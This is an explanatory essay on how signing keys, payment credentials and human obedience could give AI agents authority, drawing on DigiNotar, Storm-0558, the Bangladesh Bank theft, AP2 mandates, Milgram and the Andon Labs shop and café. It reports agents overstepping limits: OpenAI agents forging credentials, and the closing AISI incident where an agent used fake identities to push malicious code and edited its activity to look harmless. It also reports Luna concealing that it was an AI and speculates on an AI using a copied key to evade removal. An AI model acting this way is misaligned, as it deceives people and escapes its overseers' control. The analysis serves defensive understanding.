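A password usually opens one account, but a signing key can do much more if other systems accept signed statements about who people are and what they may do. Large online services depend on such statements. When a user logs in, an identity service signs a token with her name on it, and the mail service opens her mailbox because the signature is valid. Anyone with the identity service's private key can sign a token in any user's name, and the mail service will open that user's mailbox.

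An administrator can also give herself access to other people's accounts, but she normally has to change something in the system, such as a password or a permission, and an auditor may find the change. Someone who steals a signing key can sign tokens in other users' names on her own laptop, without adding an account or changing anyone's password. The user named on a token probably notices nothing, and resetting that user's password doesn't stop the thief from signing another.

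The pump maker could have a small version of this problem if its suppliers accept signed statements about who may order for the company. An agent with the signing key could then authorize a second agent to place orders, and the purchasing software would have no record of the authorization.

### Certificate authorities

A signature check is useful only if the public key belongs to its supposed owner. The pump maker could hand its public key to a supplier in person, but a browser connects to websites it has never contacted before, so it relies on certificates. These are signed statements that a particular public key belongs to a particular name, such as a web address. Organizations called certificate authorities check these claims and sign the certificates.

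A browser or operating system comes with a list of authorities whose certificates it will accept. When someone visits her bank's website, the browser follows a chain of signatures that starts from this list:

```
root authority, already on the browser's list
  → signs a certificate for an intermediate authority
    → signs a certificate for the bank's web address
      → the bank's server proves it holds the matching private key
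```

The browser checks every signature in the chain, along with the web address and the expiry dates. The root authority can keep its key offline most of the time because the intermediate authority does the everyday signing.

In the basic design, any authority on the list can sign a certificate for any website, so a bank that chooses its certificate authority carefully is still exposed to mistakes by all the others.

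### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that began as a collaboration among notaries. Browsers around the world accepted its certificates. It also issued certificates for Dutch government services and for electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the security firm Fox-IT's report on a breach of the company, found that an intruder had taken over all eight servers that managed its certificate authorities.

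The intruder entered DigiNotar's network on 17 June 2011 and issued the first fraudulent certificate on 10 July. Nine days later, staff repaired a routine test that compared the certificates issued with the company's office records, and the test showed that they did not match. DigiNotar revoked the fraudulent certificates it knew about and by the end of July thought it had contained the problem. Fox-IT eventually identified 531 fraudulent certificates and warned that there might be more.

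DigiNotar had missed a fraudulent certificate that covered Google's web addresses. In August, an attacker used it to pose as Google to people in Iran, which probably exposed their traffic and may have exposed their passwords. Browsers checked the certificate's status from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. The address count is only a rough guide to the number of victims, because many people can share one address and one person can use several.

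On 28 August, a Gmail user posted on a Google support forum that Chrome had warned him about the certificate. Chrome ran an extra check on Google's own certificates. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day, seven weeks after the intruder issued the first fraudulent one. *Operation Black Tulip*, by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, criticizes the company for not immediately reporting the attack to its customers or the government.

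The intruder had tampered with logs on DigiNotar's servers and might have issued certificates that looked almost identical to genuine ones. Revoking individual certificates was therefore not enough, because nobody could be sure which ones were safe. The Dutch government and most browser makers stopped accepting any of the company's certificates, and a court declared it bankrupt on 20 September. Lawyers, notaries and ministries had relied on its certificates, and most of the remaining public ones stayed valid until 1 November.

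### Storm-0558, 2023

Storm-0558, Microsoft's name for a hacking group that investigators link to China, obtained a key that Microsoft had made in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry. Microsoft's business email service also accepted tokens signed with this key because of a flaw in how it checked them, so the group could have opened essentially any mailbox on the service.

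The group used only a small part of this access. It entered mailboxes at 22 organizations and more than 500 related personal accounts, choosing targets of interest to an intelligence service, such as the US ambassador to China. It had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Limiting its targets probably helped it stay unnoticed, much as keeping payments small would help an agent that was diverting money.

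The State Department noticed the intrusion on 15 June, before Microsoft did. Its security staff had written their own alert for unusual access to mail, using a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. The alert had raised false alarms before, but the staff investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft the next day. Microsoft first assumed that the intruders had stolen passwords or taken over someone's device, and it took ten days to discover that they were signing their own tokens.

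Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It was still replacing consumer keys by hand, but it stopped replacing them that year after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process. Staff received no automatic alerts about the age of active keys. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the key would have been useless by 2023 if Microsoft had continued to replace its keys, and that the intrusion should never have happened.

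Microsoft fixed the problem quickly once it understood it. By 27 June it had disabled the key and cleared the stored data that depended on it, and the group almost immediately went back to trying to trick people into giving up access. But when the board reported nine months later, Microsoft still didn't know how the group had obtained the key. It had drawn up 46 hypotheses, including that the group had a quantum computer that could break the encryption.

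Microsoft suspected a link between the key and the group's 2021 intrusion into its corporate network, but had no specific evidence. If Microsoft was right, the group may have had the key for about two years before the first known use. A key can go unused for that long without giving anyone a reason to look for it, and this one would still have worked.

### The Entra ID flaw, 2025

Someone may not need to steal a signing key if the software that receives tokens does not check them properly. Many organizations use Microsoft's Entra ID to manage their employees' accounts and permissions. Each customer has its own directory, whose Global Administrators can change almost anything in it. In *One Token to rule them all*, Mollema (2025) reports that a token from his own test directory let him act as any user, including a Global Administrator, in other customers' directories. He tested this only in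 directories he was allowed to use, but believes it would have worked for every customer except probably those on separate national clouds.

Those administrator rights would have extended to the customers' email, documents and cloud computers. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), the public record of the flaw, rates its severity at 10 out of 10. The access gained in the DigiNotar and Storm-0558 intrusions would be hard to compare with this, but neither intruder could change settings across so many organizations.

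Mollema, a Dutch security researcher, reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft fixed it worldwide three days later. It is unclear how long the flaw had existed. A Microsoft vice president told The Stack (2025) that the company had found no evidence of abuse. That is only partly reassuring, because Mollema says an intruder could have read directory information without leaving any record in the customer's logs. The logs would usually have recorded changes, but as if a real administrator had made them.

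In both Microsoft cases, software failed to check how far a token's authority extended. The 2016 key and Mollema's token were both genuine, but the key was meant only for consumer accounts and the token came from a different customer's directory. Keeping the signing key perfectly secret would not have prevented the misuse of Mollema's token.

### Software signing

Software companies sign their programs so that a computer can check who made them and whether anyone has altered them since. Someone who steals a company's signing key can make their own program look like one of the company's, and a user who would refuse an unknown program may install this one.

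Code signing matters most for programs with broad access to a computer, such as drivers, which let an operating system control hardware. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) describes a default setting in Windows 11 that loads only drivers signed through Microsoft's compatibility programme. This keeps out unsigned malicious drivers, but also gives whoever controls the signing process authority over which drivers run on a very large number of machines.

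On 31 March 2026, an automated process that OpenAI used to sign its Mac applications downloaded a malicious version of Axios, a widely used software library. The process had access to the signing certificate for ChatGPT's desktop application and three other products. OpenAI concluded in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) that the attackers had probably not taken the certificate, but it decided to replace it anyway. The company found no sign that anyone had misused the certificate.

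Apple runs a second check, called notarization, on programs that developers submit before release. OpenAI arranged for Apple to refuse to notarize new programs signed with the old certificate, so Macs would block a fake ChatGPT application by default, although a user could override the block. OpenAI waited until 8 May to revoke the certificate because revoking it could also block genuine older OpenAI applications, and users needed time to update them.

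Five days after that deadline, OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) announced another replacement of signing keys. Attackers had compromised two employees' devices and taken a limited number of credentials from code repositories those employees could access. The repositories contained signing certificates, so OpenAI replaced its keys for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android, including the new Mac certificate. The company had been introducing stronger protections since the first attack, but those two devices did not have them yet. It again found no misuse.

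### What the defences leave open

A company can keep its private key in a hardware security module, a device that signs on request but is designed never to release the key. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that the company moved its main token-signing keys into such modules and now replaces the keys automatically. These modules make keys much harder to copy, but the intruder at DigiNotar was still able to have the company's module sign certificates while the keys were active. According to Hoogstraaten and colleagues, staff activated the keys with smartcards, and the card for one certificate authority had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout the intrusion. A key can't sign anything until someone activates it, but most companies need their keys active to do business.

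Public certificate logs are a response to the kind of fraud that DigiNotar suffered. Authorities submit the certificates they issue to these logs. Anyone can read the logs, and their operators can add entries but can't secretly change existing ones. Chrome and other major browsers refuse a new website certificate unless it comes with proof of logging. If such logs had existed in 2011, Google could have spotted a certificate for its own addresses that it had never requested. The logs don't stop an authority from issuing a bad certificate, though, and a small company that never checks them may not find out about one. They also cover only website certificates, so they would not have shown Storm-0558's tokens.

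A provider can limit the damage from a stolen key by using separate keys for separate customers. Microsoft had one key that signed tokens for all its consumer users, whereas the Cyber Safety Review Board found that Amazon and Oracle already gave each customer separate keys. Mollema thinks his attack would probably not have crossed from Microsoft's public cloud into its national clouds, because those have their own signing keys. But separate keys only help if the receiving software checks which customers each key covers. Microsoft says its standard, centrally maintained code now performs more than 94% of its internal checks on Entra ID tokens.

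Replacing keys regularly, known as rotation, limits how long a stolen key works. The Cyber Safety Review Board suggests monthly rotation as an example. A thief could still read a lot of email in a month, and a thief with access to the company's key storage can take the next key too. Rotation can also go wrong, as it did in Microsoft's outage, so companies may be tempted to put it off.

Another defence is to keep a record of every token issued and reject any token that isn't in it. Google relies on this method as far as it can, and it would have exposed Storm-0558's tokens because Microsoft had never issued them. The record is less useful against an intruder who controls the issuing system, which may record a fraudulent token as genuine. It also can't protect outside services that accept a provider's tokens without checking the record.

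### What an AI system could do with a key

People carried out the DigiNotar and Storm-0558 intrusions, but AI agents have also forged credentials. OpenAI's agents did so to regain administrator access to the company's package service. An AI system with a major identity provider's signing key could forge credentials across many organizations, posing as a different employee at each one, and give tokens to copies of itself.

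A copied key would also make the purchasing agent harder to remove. If the pump maker closed the agent's account, the agent could use a copy of the company's key on another machine to go on signing orders until the suppliers stopped accepting the key. If the key were kept in a hardware module, the agent could not sign once it lost access to the module, although orders it had already signed might still go through.

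An agent might not need to hold the signing key to get its code signed. Many companies sign software automatically during release, so a coding agent that can approve its own changes and start a release can get the company's signature on whatever it has written. Keeping the key in a hardware module would not prevent this, because the module would sign the agent's release like any other. Requiring a person to review the code before signing, or requiring signatures from two separately held keys, would make this harder.

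A key gives no authority over anyone who doesn't accept it. The pump maker's key for signing orders is useless at a bank that requires a different one. A signing key also doesn't normally let its holder decrypt files. An AI system with a fraudulent certificate for a website would still have to redirect visitors to its own server, as the attacker in Iran did, and one with a software company's key would have to get people to install the programs it signed.

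The people who accept a key can also make it worthless by refusing it. DigiNotar's private keys could still produce mathematically valid signatures in October 2011, just as they could in June, but browsers no longer accepted them. Refusing a key is harder when many people depend on it for legitimate purposes. OpenAI waited four weeks to revoke a certificate that it already treated as compromised, and an AI system that held the key to something more essential might have longer to use it.

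## Payment authority

If the pump maker takes away its agent's right to order castings, it can often cancel the outstanding orders too, but it usually can't cancel a bank transfer that has already gone through.

### From instruction to settlement

Suppose the purchasing agent pays an $8,000 invoice from a foundry abroad. It sends a payment order to the pump maker's bank, using a credential the company gave it. The bank checks the credential, the agent's spending limit, the account balance and whether the foundry is under sanctions. If every check passes, the bank debits the pump maker's account.

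If the pump maker's bank has no direct relationship with the foundry's bank, it sends an instruction to a third bank, where both hold accounts, through SWIFT, a messaging network for banks. SWIFT carries messages but no money. It lets the third bank confirm that the instruction came from the pump maker's bank. The third bank then makes its own checks and moves $8,000 from one bank's account to the other's, and the foundry's bank credits the foundry.

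None of these banks knows whether the castings arrived or whether the foundry charged the right price. Only the pump maker can check, and it may have delegated those checks to the agent that sends the payment.

A payment is final when the sender can no longer take it back without the recipient's consent or a court order. On Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's network for large dollar transfers, a payment becomes final once the Fed credits the receiving bank. The sender can still ask for the money back or sue for it, as Citibank did after mistakenly paying Revlon's lenders. When someone pays by card, the issuer approves the purchase within seconds, but the money usually moves a day or more later, and the cardholder can dispute the charge for weeks after that. A company whose AI agent pays by card therefore has more time to notice a mistake than one whose agent sends wire transfers.

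### The Bangladesh Bank theft

Between 8.36 pm on Thursday 4 February 2016 and 3.59 am the next day, thieves sent 35 payment orders from Bangladesh's central bank to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where the central bank kept an account. The orders totalled about $951 million. The Daily Star, a Bangladeshi newspaper, reports that the thieves used the username and password of an official in the accounts and budgeting department.

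The New York Fed released five of the orders, worth $101 million. It later said in its defense that SWIFT had "fully authenticated" the instructions, according to Reuters' *Here's How the Fed Defended Allegations of Stolen Bangladesh Funds* (2016). But authentication could only show that the orders came from Bangladesh Bank's systems under a valid login, which the thieves had.

The spelling mistake that often gets credit for stopping the theft saved only $20 million. The thieves had addressed a payment to a "fundation" in Sri Lanka. According to The Daily Star's *How millions from the Bangladesh Bank heist disappeared*, this led Deutsche Bank, which was passing the money on, and a Sri Lankan bank to contact Bangladesh Bank, and the money was returned. Another 30 orders, worth $850 million, never left New York. Fortune (2016), citing a Bloomberg report on an internal Bangladesh Bank document,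 attributes this to questions about the recipients. The same document called the New York Fed's release of the other five orders "a major lapse". The Fed denied any wrongdoing.

So the checks that worked were on the recipients of the money. Staff at other institutions could carry out these checks, and the stolen login did not help in passing them.

The timing also helped the thieves. Bangladesh's weekend began on Friday and New York's on Saturday, and Monday was a holiday in the Philippines, where the other $81 million had gone. The New York Fed sent two messages on the Thursday about "doubtful" orders, but Financial Advisor, an American trade magazine, reports that Bangladesh Bank had few staff in over the weekend and a faulty printer, and did not detect the fraud until Saturday. It then e-mailed and faxed a stop order to New York, where nobody answered the phone until after the weekend.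 By then it was too late to stop the four payments to the Philippines, which the New York Fed had cleared within a few minutes.

| | Amount | Share of the amount ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered | $951 million | 100% |
| Released by the New York Fed | $101 million | 10.6% |
| Sent to the Philippines | $81 million | 8.5% |
| Still missing in November 2016 | about $65 million | about 7% |

The last row uses Firstpost's *Bangladesh retrieves a fifth of the $81 million heist from Philippines* (2016), which puts the recovery at just under a fifth. The login had a nominal reach of about $129 million an hour for more than seven hours, but the thieves kept only about 7% of the money they ordered transferred. The $65 million they kept is still more than forty times the average loss in ACFE's study of workplace fraud.

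Such checks don't always last. Six months after the theft, the two central banks agreed to withdraw the extra security measures they had introduced in response, according to Reuters' *NY Fed and Bangladesh's Central Bank Are Scaling Back Cybersecurity Measures* (2016).

### How an agent gets the right to pay

If a company gave its agent a card number, the agent could buy anything the card allowed, and a merchant could not tell what the company had wanted. In 2025 Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which instead gives the agent a mandate, a signed statement of what the agent may buy or pay. South describes the original version, which had one mandate for the user's general instruction and another for the particular basket of goods. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, has a checkout mandate for the goods and a payment mandate for the money.

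Suppose the agent finds 200 bearings for $4,200 while the purchasing manager is at her desk. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the supplier signs a checkout listing the items and prices. The agent has this checkout displayed to the manager on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model may control. Her approval produces two signed mandates containing a fingerprint of the supplier's checkout. Her card provider checks the payment mandate and issues a credential for this purchase. The supplier checks that the checkout is the one it signed, and its payment processor checks that the credential covers it.

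The manager can also sign "open" mandates in advance, so that the agent can complete the purchase while the manager is away. These set limits on the purchase without specifying it exactly, and they name the agent's public key so that no other agent can use them. The agent later chooses the bearings and signs the final mandates itself, and the card provider and the supplier check that the purchase is within the limits. AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, and the sample in its documentation lasts an hour.

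OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released a different scheme in September 2025. Under its *Delegated Payment Spec*, OpenAI requests a token from the merchant's payment processor when a user buys something in ChatGPT. The token works once, for a single merchant and checkout.

| | AP2, manager approves the purchase | AP2, manager sets limits in advance | OpenAI–Stripe token |
|---|---|---|---|
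| Payee | One named supplier | Any supplier on a list | One merchant |
| Amount | Exact | A range, and a total if she sets one | Up to a maximum |
| Time | At once or on a set date | A range of dates, with rules for repeat payments | Once, before the token expires |
| Purpose | The exact items | Acceptable items | One checkout |

Even with limits set in advance, the agent still chooses the supplier, the price and when to buy. It also decides whether the factory needs bearings, because no mandate covers that. The agent drafts the limits that the manager signs, so they protect her only if she reads them. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of AP2, warns that someone may manipulate the information the agent relies on before anyone signs.

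A mandate doesn't determine who gets the money back after a mistake either. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) notes that AP2 does not itself define reimbursement or dispute resolution. AP2 works with any payment method, so the pump maker's chances of a refund depend mostly on whether the agent used a card or a bank transfer.

### How much agents pay so far

The available figures mostly concern shopping and are small. In December 2025, Visa had counted only "hundreds" of purchases by agents in its pilots, according to Small Business Trends' *Visa Leads Push for AI-Powered Shopping as Secure Transactions Take Off*. By November 2026, Visa (2026) reported that more than 175 card issuers in 45 markets and more than 140 companies on the merchants' side were taking part in its programme for agent payments. These companies have signed up to test such payments, so we can infer little from these counts about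 how much money agents spend.

Mastercard's chief executive told investors in the autumn of 2026 that the market was in its "early days". The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* reports that volumes were rising every week but were not yet significant. Cointelegraph's *OpenAI launches AI payments in ChatGPT with Visa, Mastercard and Amex* quotes the research firm Juniper's 2026 estimate of $8 billion worldwide, which would still be a tiny share of card spending. Aviv and colleagues could not find a complete public deployment of AP2 to test, so they built their own.

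The Keyword reports that only around 12 of Shopify's millions of merchants ever went live with Instant Checkout, the ChatGPT feature that used the Stripe scheme, and in March 2026 OpenAI returned to merchants' own checkouts. OpenAI tried again in November with ChatGPT Wallet, which *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says is initially for Pro subscribers in the United States. The user approves the items, total and card for every purchase, for example with a fingerprint, and the card network then issues a token that stands in for the real card number. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* reports that OpenAI expects to later let users set spending limits and approve purchases in advance.

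A test by Visa gives some reason to wait before letting AI models make payments. Visa tested 22 models on 15 shopping tasks in which the customer left some requirements unsaid, and the models failed 42.8% of the runs. In 54% of the failures the model bought something, so about 23% of all runs ended in a purchase that Visa judged unjustified. Some of those purchases might have suited the customer, because Visa also failed models for not asking enough questions. A spending limit would have stopped few of the unsuitable purchases, because a product that doesn't meet the customer's requirements can cost less than one that does.

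None of this covers agents that pay company invoices through ordinary bank logins, as the pump maker's agent does. Those payments may look like any other transfer from the company, so card networks' figures are a poor guide to them.

### Limits on each payment and on the total

Suppose the pump maker lets its agent pay up to $5,000 at a time and sets no other limit. The agent could then spend $500,000 in 100 permitted payments, which would take less than two hours at one payment a minute. The limit also does little to stop a large payment to one supplier, because the agent can split a $40,000 invoice into eight payments of $5,000.

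A total limit closes this gap. In AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the part of the documentation that defines the limits, a payment passes the budget check only if

amount requested + amount already spent ≤ total budget

With a total limit of $50,000, the agent in the example could make only ten payments of $5,000. A limit on the number of payments has a similar effect, since twelve monthly payments of up to $5,000 can't exceed $60,000.

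Spending limits can be looser than they look. Stripe lets businesses issue payment cards, and its *Issuing spending controls* describes a default limit of $500 a day for a new card if the business sets none. If the pump maker sets only a limit of $5,000 per purchase, the daily default apparently no longer applies, so the card would allow far more spending in a day than if the company had set no limit.

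AP2's documentation defines the maximum for a single payment in cents but gives 100.50 as an example, and it doesn't specify whether the total budget is in cents or dollars. If the manager's software records a $5,000 budget in cents, as 500,000, and the card provider's software reads that number as dollars, the agent has a budget of $500,000.

### Several agents spending at once

A total limit can fail even when everyone reads it correctly. Suppose two purchasing agents share a budget of $50,000, of which they have spent $46,000, and both try to pay $4,000 at the same moment:

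```
agent A asks for $4,000 → system reads $46,000 spent → allowed
agent B asks for $4,000 → system reads $46,000 spent → allowed
both payments go out    → $54,000 spent
```

Neither agent has done anything wrong. The system checked the second request before recording the first payment. The overspend here is only $4,000, but it grows with the number of agents, and software can spend from one budget much faster than people usually do. Stripe warns that its running totals can lag by up to 30 seconds. If 100 copies of an agent each paid $5,000 within that time, they could in principle spend $500,000 against a limit of $50,000, provided the account held enough money and no other check stopped them.

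The remedy is to reserve the money before paying it. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a company that sells this kind of control, proposes a system that reserves the amount in a single step, which no other request can interrupt, and only then issues a credential for the payment. In the example, agent A's request would reduce the available budget to zero, so agent B's would fail. If A's payment then failed, the system could release the $4,000 for B to use.

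When a payment's outcome is unclear, perhaps because a bank's reply went missing, the system has to keep the money reserved or risk spending it twice. The factory may then have to wait for its bearings. Every payment also has to go through the same record. If an AP2 mandate let the agent use cards from two issuers, and each issuer counted only its own payments, the agent might be able to spend the budget twice.

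Some products don't enforce totals yet. FariGate's software, which checks AP2 mandates, records the total budget as evidence but leaves enforcement to a later version. An auditor using it would find out about the 100 payments of $5,000 after the agent had made them, when any sent by bank transfer might already be final.

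## Instructions that people follow

When the purchasing agent tells the warehouse to hold a lorry until noon, the warehouse manager decides whether to do it, and he usually does without asking why. No token or spending limit controls whether the lorry is held.

### Why people obey without checking

The German sociologist Max Weber, in *Economy and Society* (1922), defined authority as the probability that a given group of people will obey a given command. He thought people accept authority as legitimate on three grounds: custom, as with a hereditary chief; devotion to an exceptional person; or rules. Most companies run on rules, under which an employee obeys whoever properly holds an office, and only on matters that belong to that office. An AI agent that the company puts in charge of purchasing can therefore get much of the obedience the previous purchasing manager had, without having to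 win anyone's loyalty.

Chester Barnard, who ran a telephone company in New Jersey, argued in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938) that the person who receives an order decides whether it has authority. He thought people accept an order if they understand it, can carry it out, and believe it fits both the organization's purpose and their own interests. They seldom consider these conditions, because most orders fall within their "zone of indifference". The zone is wider the more the job's benefits outweigh its burdens. Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea of this zone to AI agents.

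Barnard also separated the authority of a position from the authority people give someone because they respect her ability. A new AI manager starts with only the first kind but might later earn the second. Staff who think it knows far more than they do may hesitate to correct it. Tomašev and colleagues call this problem among people an "authority gradient", an aviation term for a gap in rank or experience so wide that junior staff don't voice their concerns.

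### The obedience experiments

For *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), the psychologist Stanley Milgram told 40 men that they were helping with research on memory. The experimenter instructed each man to shock another volunteer for every wrong answer, moving up one switch at a time from 15 volts to 450. The shocks were fake and the other volunteer was an accomplice, who pounded on the wall at 300 volts and later fell silent. Whenever a participant hesitated, the experimenter told him to continue. Twenty-six of the 40 went up to 450 volts.

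In Milgram's later variations, obedience fell when the person giving orders was absent or had no official role. When the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, only 9 of 40 participants continued to the strongest shock, and some secretly gave weaker shocks than he had asked for. When the orders came from someone who seemed to be just another volunteer, 4 of 20 continued to the strongest shock. An AI manager that sends text messages has an official role, as the experimenter did, but it is also absent, as he was when he gave orders by telephone.

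Jerry Burger repeated Milgram's experiment in 2009 but stopped it after 150 volts, the point at which the accomplice first demanded to be let out. Of his 40 participants, 28 were ready to go on, compared with 33 of 40 in the matching version of the original study. None of Burger's participants continued after the experimenter used his most forceful line, telling them they had no other choice. The psychologists Alex Haslam and Stephen Reicher think that people in these studies continued because they believed in the research rather than because they felt bound to obey. If so, people might be more likely to do an unpleasant task when an AI manager explains its purpose than when it insists.

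Milgram's numbers probably overstate how many people will hurt someone on command. Gina Perry found in his archives that many participants had doubted the shocks were real. In a later reanalysis, she and her colleagues found that participants who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop.

In a 1966 study, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues telephoned 22 hospital nurses on duty, having a caller pose as a doctor they did not know and tell each to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug. The label gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose, and hospital rules did not allow such orders by telephone. Twenty-one nurses set out to give the drug, which was harmless, before an observer stopped them. When the researchers described the situation to other nurses, nearly all said they would have refused.

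Rank and Jacobson ran a similar study in 1977, but used a drug the nurses knew well and let them talk to colleagues. Only 2 of 18 nurses were prepared to give the overdose. The two studies differ in several ways, so it is hard to say which change mattered most, but people who know the work and can ask someone else seem much harder to misdirect.

Researchers have also tested whether people obey robots. In a 2013 experiment by Cormier and colleagues, participants had to rename computer files for up to 80 minutes, a task chosen because it was tedious. When they asked to stop, a human experimenter or a small humanoid robot told them to continue. With the human, 86% stayed to the end, compared with 46% with the robot. But in a 2023 version of Milgram's shock experiment by Grzyb and colleagues, 90% of participants obeyed whether the experimenter was a robot or a person.

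Both samples were small. People in either study could also reasonably assume that human researchers were responsible for the robot and would not let anything terrible happen. This weakens the studies as evidence about whether people obey robots as such, but it matters less here because people are also responsible for an AI manager at a company.

### What a false claim can achieve

Hofling's caller had no authority over the nurses and only claimed to be a doctor. In business email compromise, criminals similarly pose as an executive or a supplier, often from a real mailbox they have broken into, and ask an employee to send money. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 24,768 complaints of this kind, with losses of about $3.05 billion, or $123,000 per complaint. The report for 2024 counted 21,442 complaints and losses of $2.77 billion.

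Reported losses from ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, came to only $32 million in 2025. The FBI warns that this figure is artificially low because it normally excludes lost business and some victims report no amount. Even so, asking an employee for money pays criminals well compared with attacking her computer.

So far AI accounts for little of this. Victims mentioned it in 135 of the complaints about business email compromise, and those 135 involved about $30 million, or 1% of the losses. Their average loss was $224,000, nearly twice the overall average, though a few large cases could explain that. The true share is probably higher, since the recipient of a well-written email can't tell whether a person or a language model wrote it.

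The best-known case involving AI happened at Arup, a British engineering firm, in early 2024. An employee in Hong Kong received a message, apparently from the finance chief in London, about a confidential transaction. The employee was suspicious at first, but then joined a video call in which the finance chief and other colleagues were all deepfakes. After the call, the employee made 15 transfers totaling about $25 million.

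The thieves had no authority to make payments, but the employee did, and the bank had no reason to doubt a genuine customer's instructions. The employee had checked, in a way, by looking at the people on the call, but the thieves had set up the call. Calling the finance chief on a number already in the company's directory would probably have stopped the fraud before the first transfer.

### Software that already manages people

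Many people already take instructions from software that their employer or platform has openly put in charge. Tomašev and colleagues describe algorithmic management systems in ride-hailing and logistics that assign tasks, decide their order, set targets and enforce rules of conduct. A driver goes where the app sends her, whether or not she finds it persuasive, because the company behind it controls her access to paid work.

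Tomašev and colleagues also cite research that links such systems to stress, health risks and worse jobs. These harms suggest that people will tolerate a lot from a software manager when their income depends on it.

Most of these systems choose from a short list of instructions that the company designed. A language model can write any instruction, so it could direct much more varied work. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) predict a rise in "AI-directed human labour", which Tomašev and colleagues say may greatly increase economic output. The reasoning is that AI systems may become good at planning work before there are enough robots to carry it out. Lukas Petersson, who runs the startup Andon Labs, similarly predicts in NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* that AI systems will be "bottlenecked by physical labour".

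### A shop and a café with AI managers

Andon Labs tests AI agents by letting them run real businesses. For a shop in San Francisco, it signed a three-year lease and gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a corporate card and an instruction to make a profit. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after one call of 5 to 15 minutes. It sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked, and explained that saying so in the advert would probably deter good applicants.

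Luna hired two full-time workers, but Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs is their formal employer and guarantees their pay. This arrangement gives Luna authority over them, because the company that pays them has told them to follow Luna's instructions. It also limits that authority, because a worker who argues with Luna still gets paid. The company says that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone.

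In August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired someone. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The Next Web reported that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and that it recommended dismissal only after people at the company told it to look up its own rules and reconsider the worker. People then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Petersson thought a human boss would have acted much sooner.

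The shop also had trouble when Luna was offline. Two visitors tried to buy mugs, but the employee on duty could not take payment because nobody had authorized it. The visitors spent about two weeks arranging the purchase by email, and the mugs arrived broken.

Andon Labs opened its café in Stockholm in April 2026. Associated Press' *The barista is human* (2026) says that an agent named Mona, then running on Google's Gemini, oversaw almost everything except making and serving the coffee. Mona's mistakes show how people respond to odd orders.

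In the first week Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. The staff told it they couldn't cook them. According to Andon Labs, quoted in Willison (2026), Mona suggested a high-speed oven, and the staff replied that the eggs would probably explode. The staff later set up a "Hall of Shame", a shelf where customers could see Mona's stranger purchases, such as 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves.

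The staff also repaired some of the damage. ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע*, an Israeli report, says that Mona missed the deadline for ordering fresh bread several times, so the staff bought baked goods at a supermarket. One of them said it would have been very hard for Mona to manage without someone there to fix things. Such repairs can keep an incompetent manager in place longer, because the owner sees the café open every morning and may not notice the staff's extra work.

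Mona's suppliers seem to have been more obedient than its staff. They delivered thousands of gloves to a café that, according to Happy Mag's *Stockholm let an AI run a café*, had two employees. Barnard's theory predicts this difference, since a supplier has little reason to question a customer who pays, whereas the baristas would have had to clean exploded egg out of the oven.

Happy Mag reports that Mona also messaged staff outside working hours, forgot their holiday requests and asked them to put business expenses on their personal credit cards, which few human managers could expect staff to do either.

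These stories come mostly from Andon Labs and journalists it welcomed. They involve a handful of workers who knew they were part of an experiment and could appeal to people at the company, and the instructions were obviously silly. Nobody tested whether the baristas would have followed a harmful instruction that looked normal. Mona may also have made its staff more careful. One barista told Swedish media that he worried at every delivery because he never knew what Mona had ordered.

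Such wariness may not last. ynet reports that Mona spent about $38,000 and earned $9,000 in its first months, and that it began to cut back on the wild orders after Andon Labs moved it to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. As AI managers make fewer silly mistakes, their staff will have less reason to check each instruction closely, and people who approve an AI's proposals may relax too.

### The maintainer who refused

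In July 2026, an AI agent tried to get a stranger to follow its instructions, though it had no authority over them. The agent was taking part in a difficult hacking exercise on a simulated network, run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI had given agents access to the open internet and switched off some of their usual safeguards. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

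In the most serious attempt, the agent proposed a change containing malicious code to an open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An ordinary GitHub account was enough to propose the change, but one of the maintainers, who look after the project, had to approve it. The agent researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change.

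The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered coming back under a new identity. It also sent messages and files to other people, hoping that they or their AI coding tools would run its code. One member of the public suspected a trap and opened the code only in an isolated environment. The activity ran from 25 to 28 July, and AISI shut down the runs within an hour of its first security alert.

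The agent's fake supporters could make its proposal look popular, but they had no authority over the maintainer, who could examine the code and refuse it without losing anything. The Arup employee was in a much weaker position, because the request for money appeared to come from the company's finance chief.

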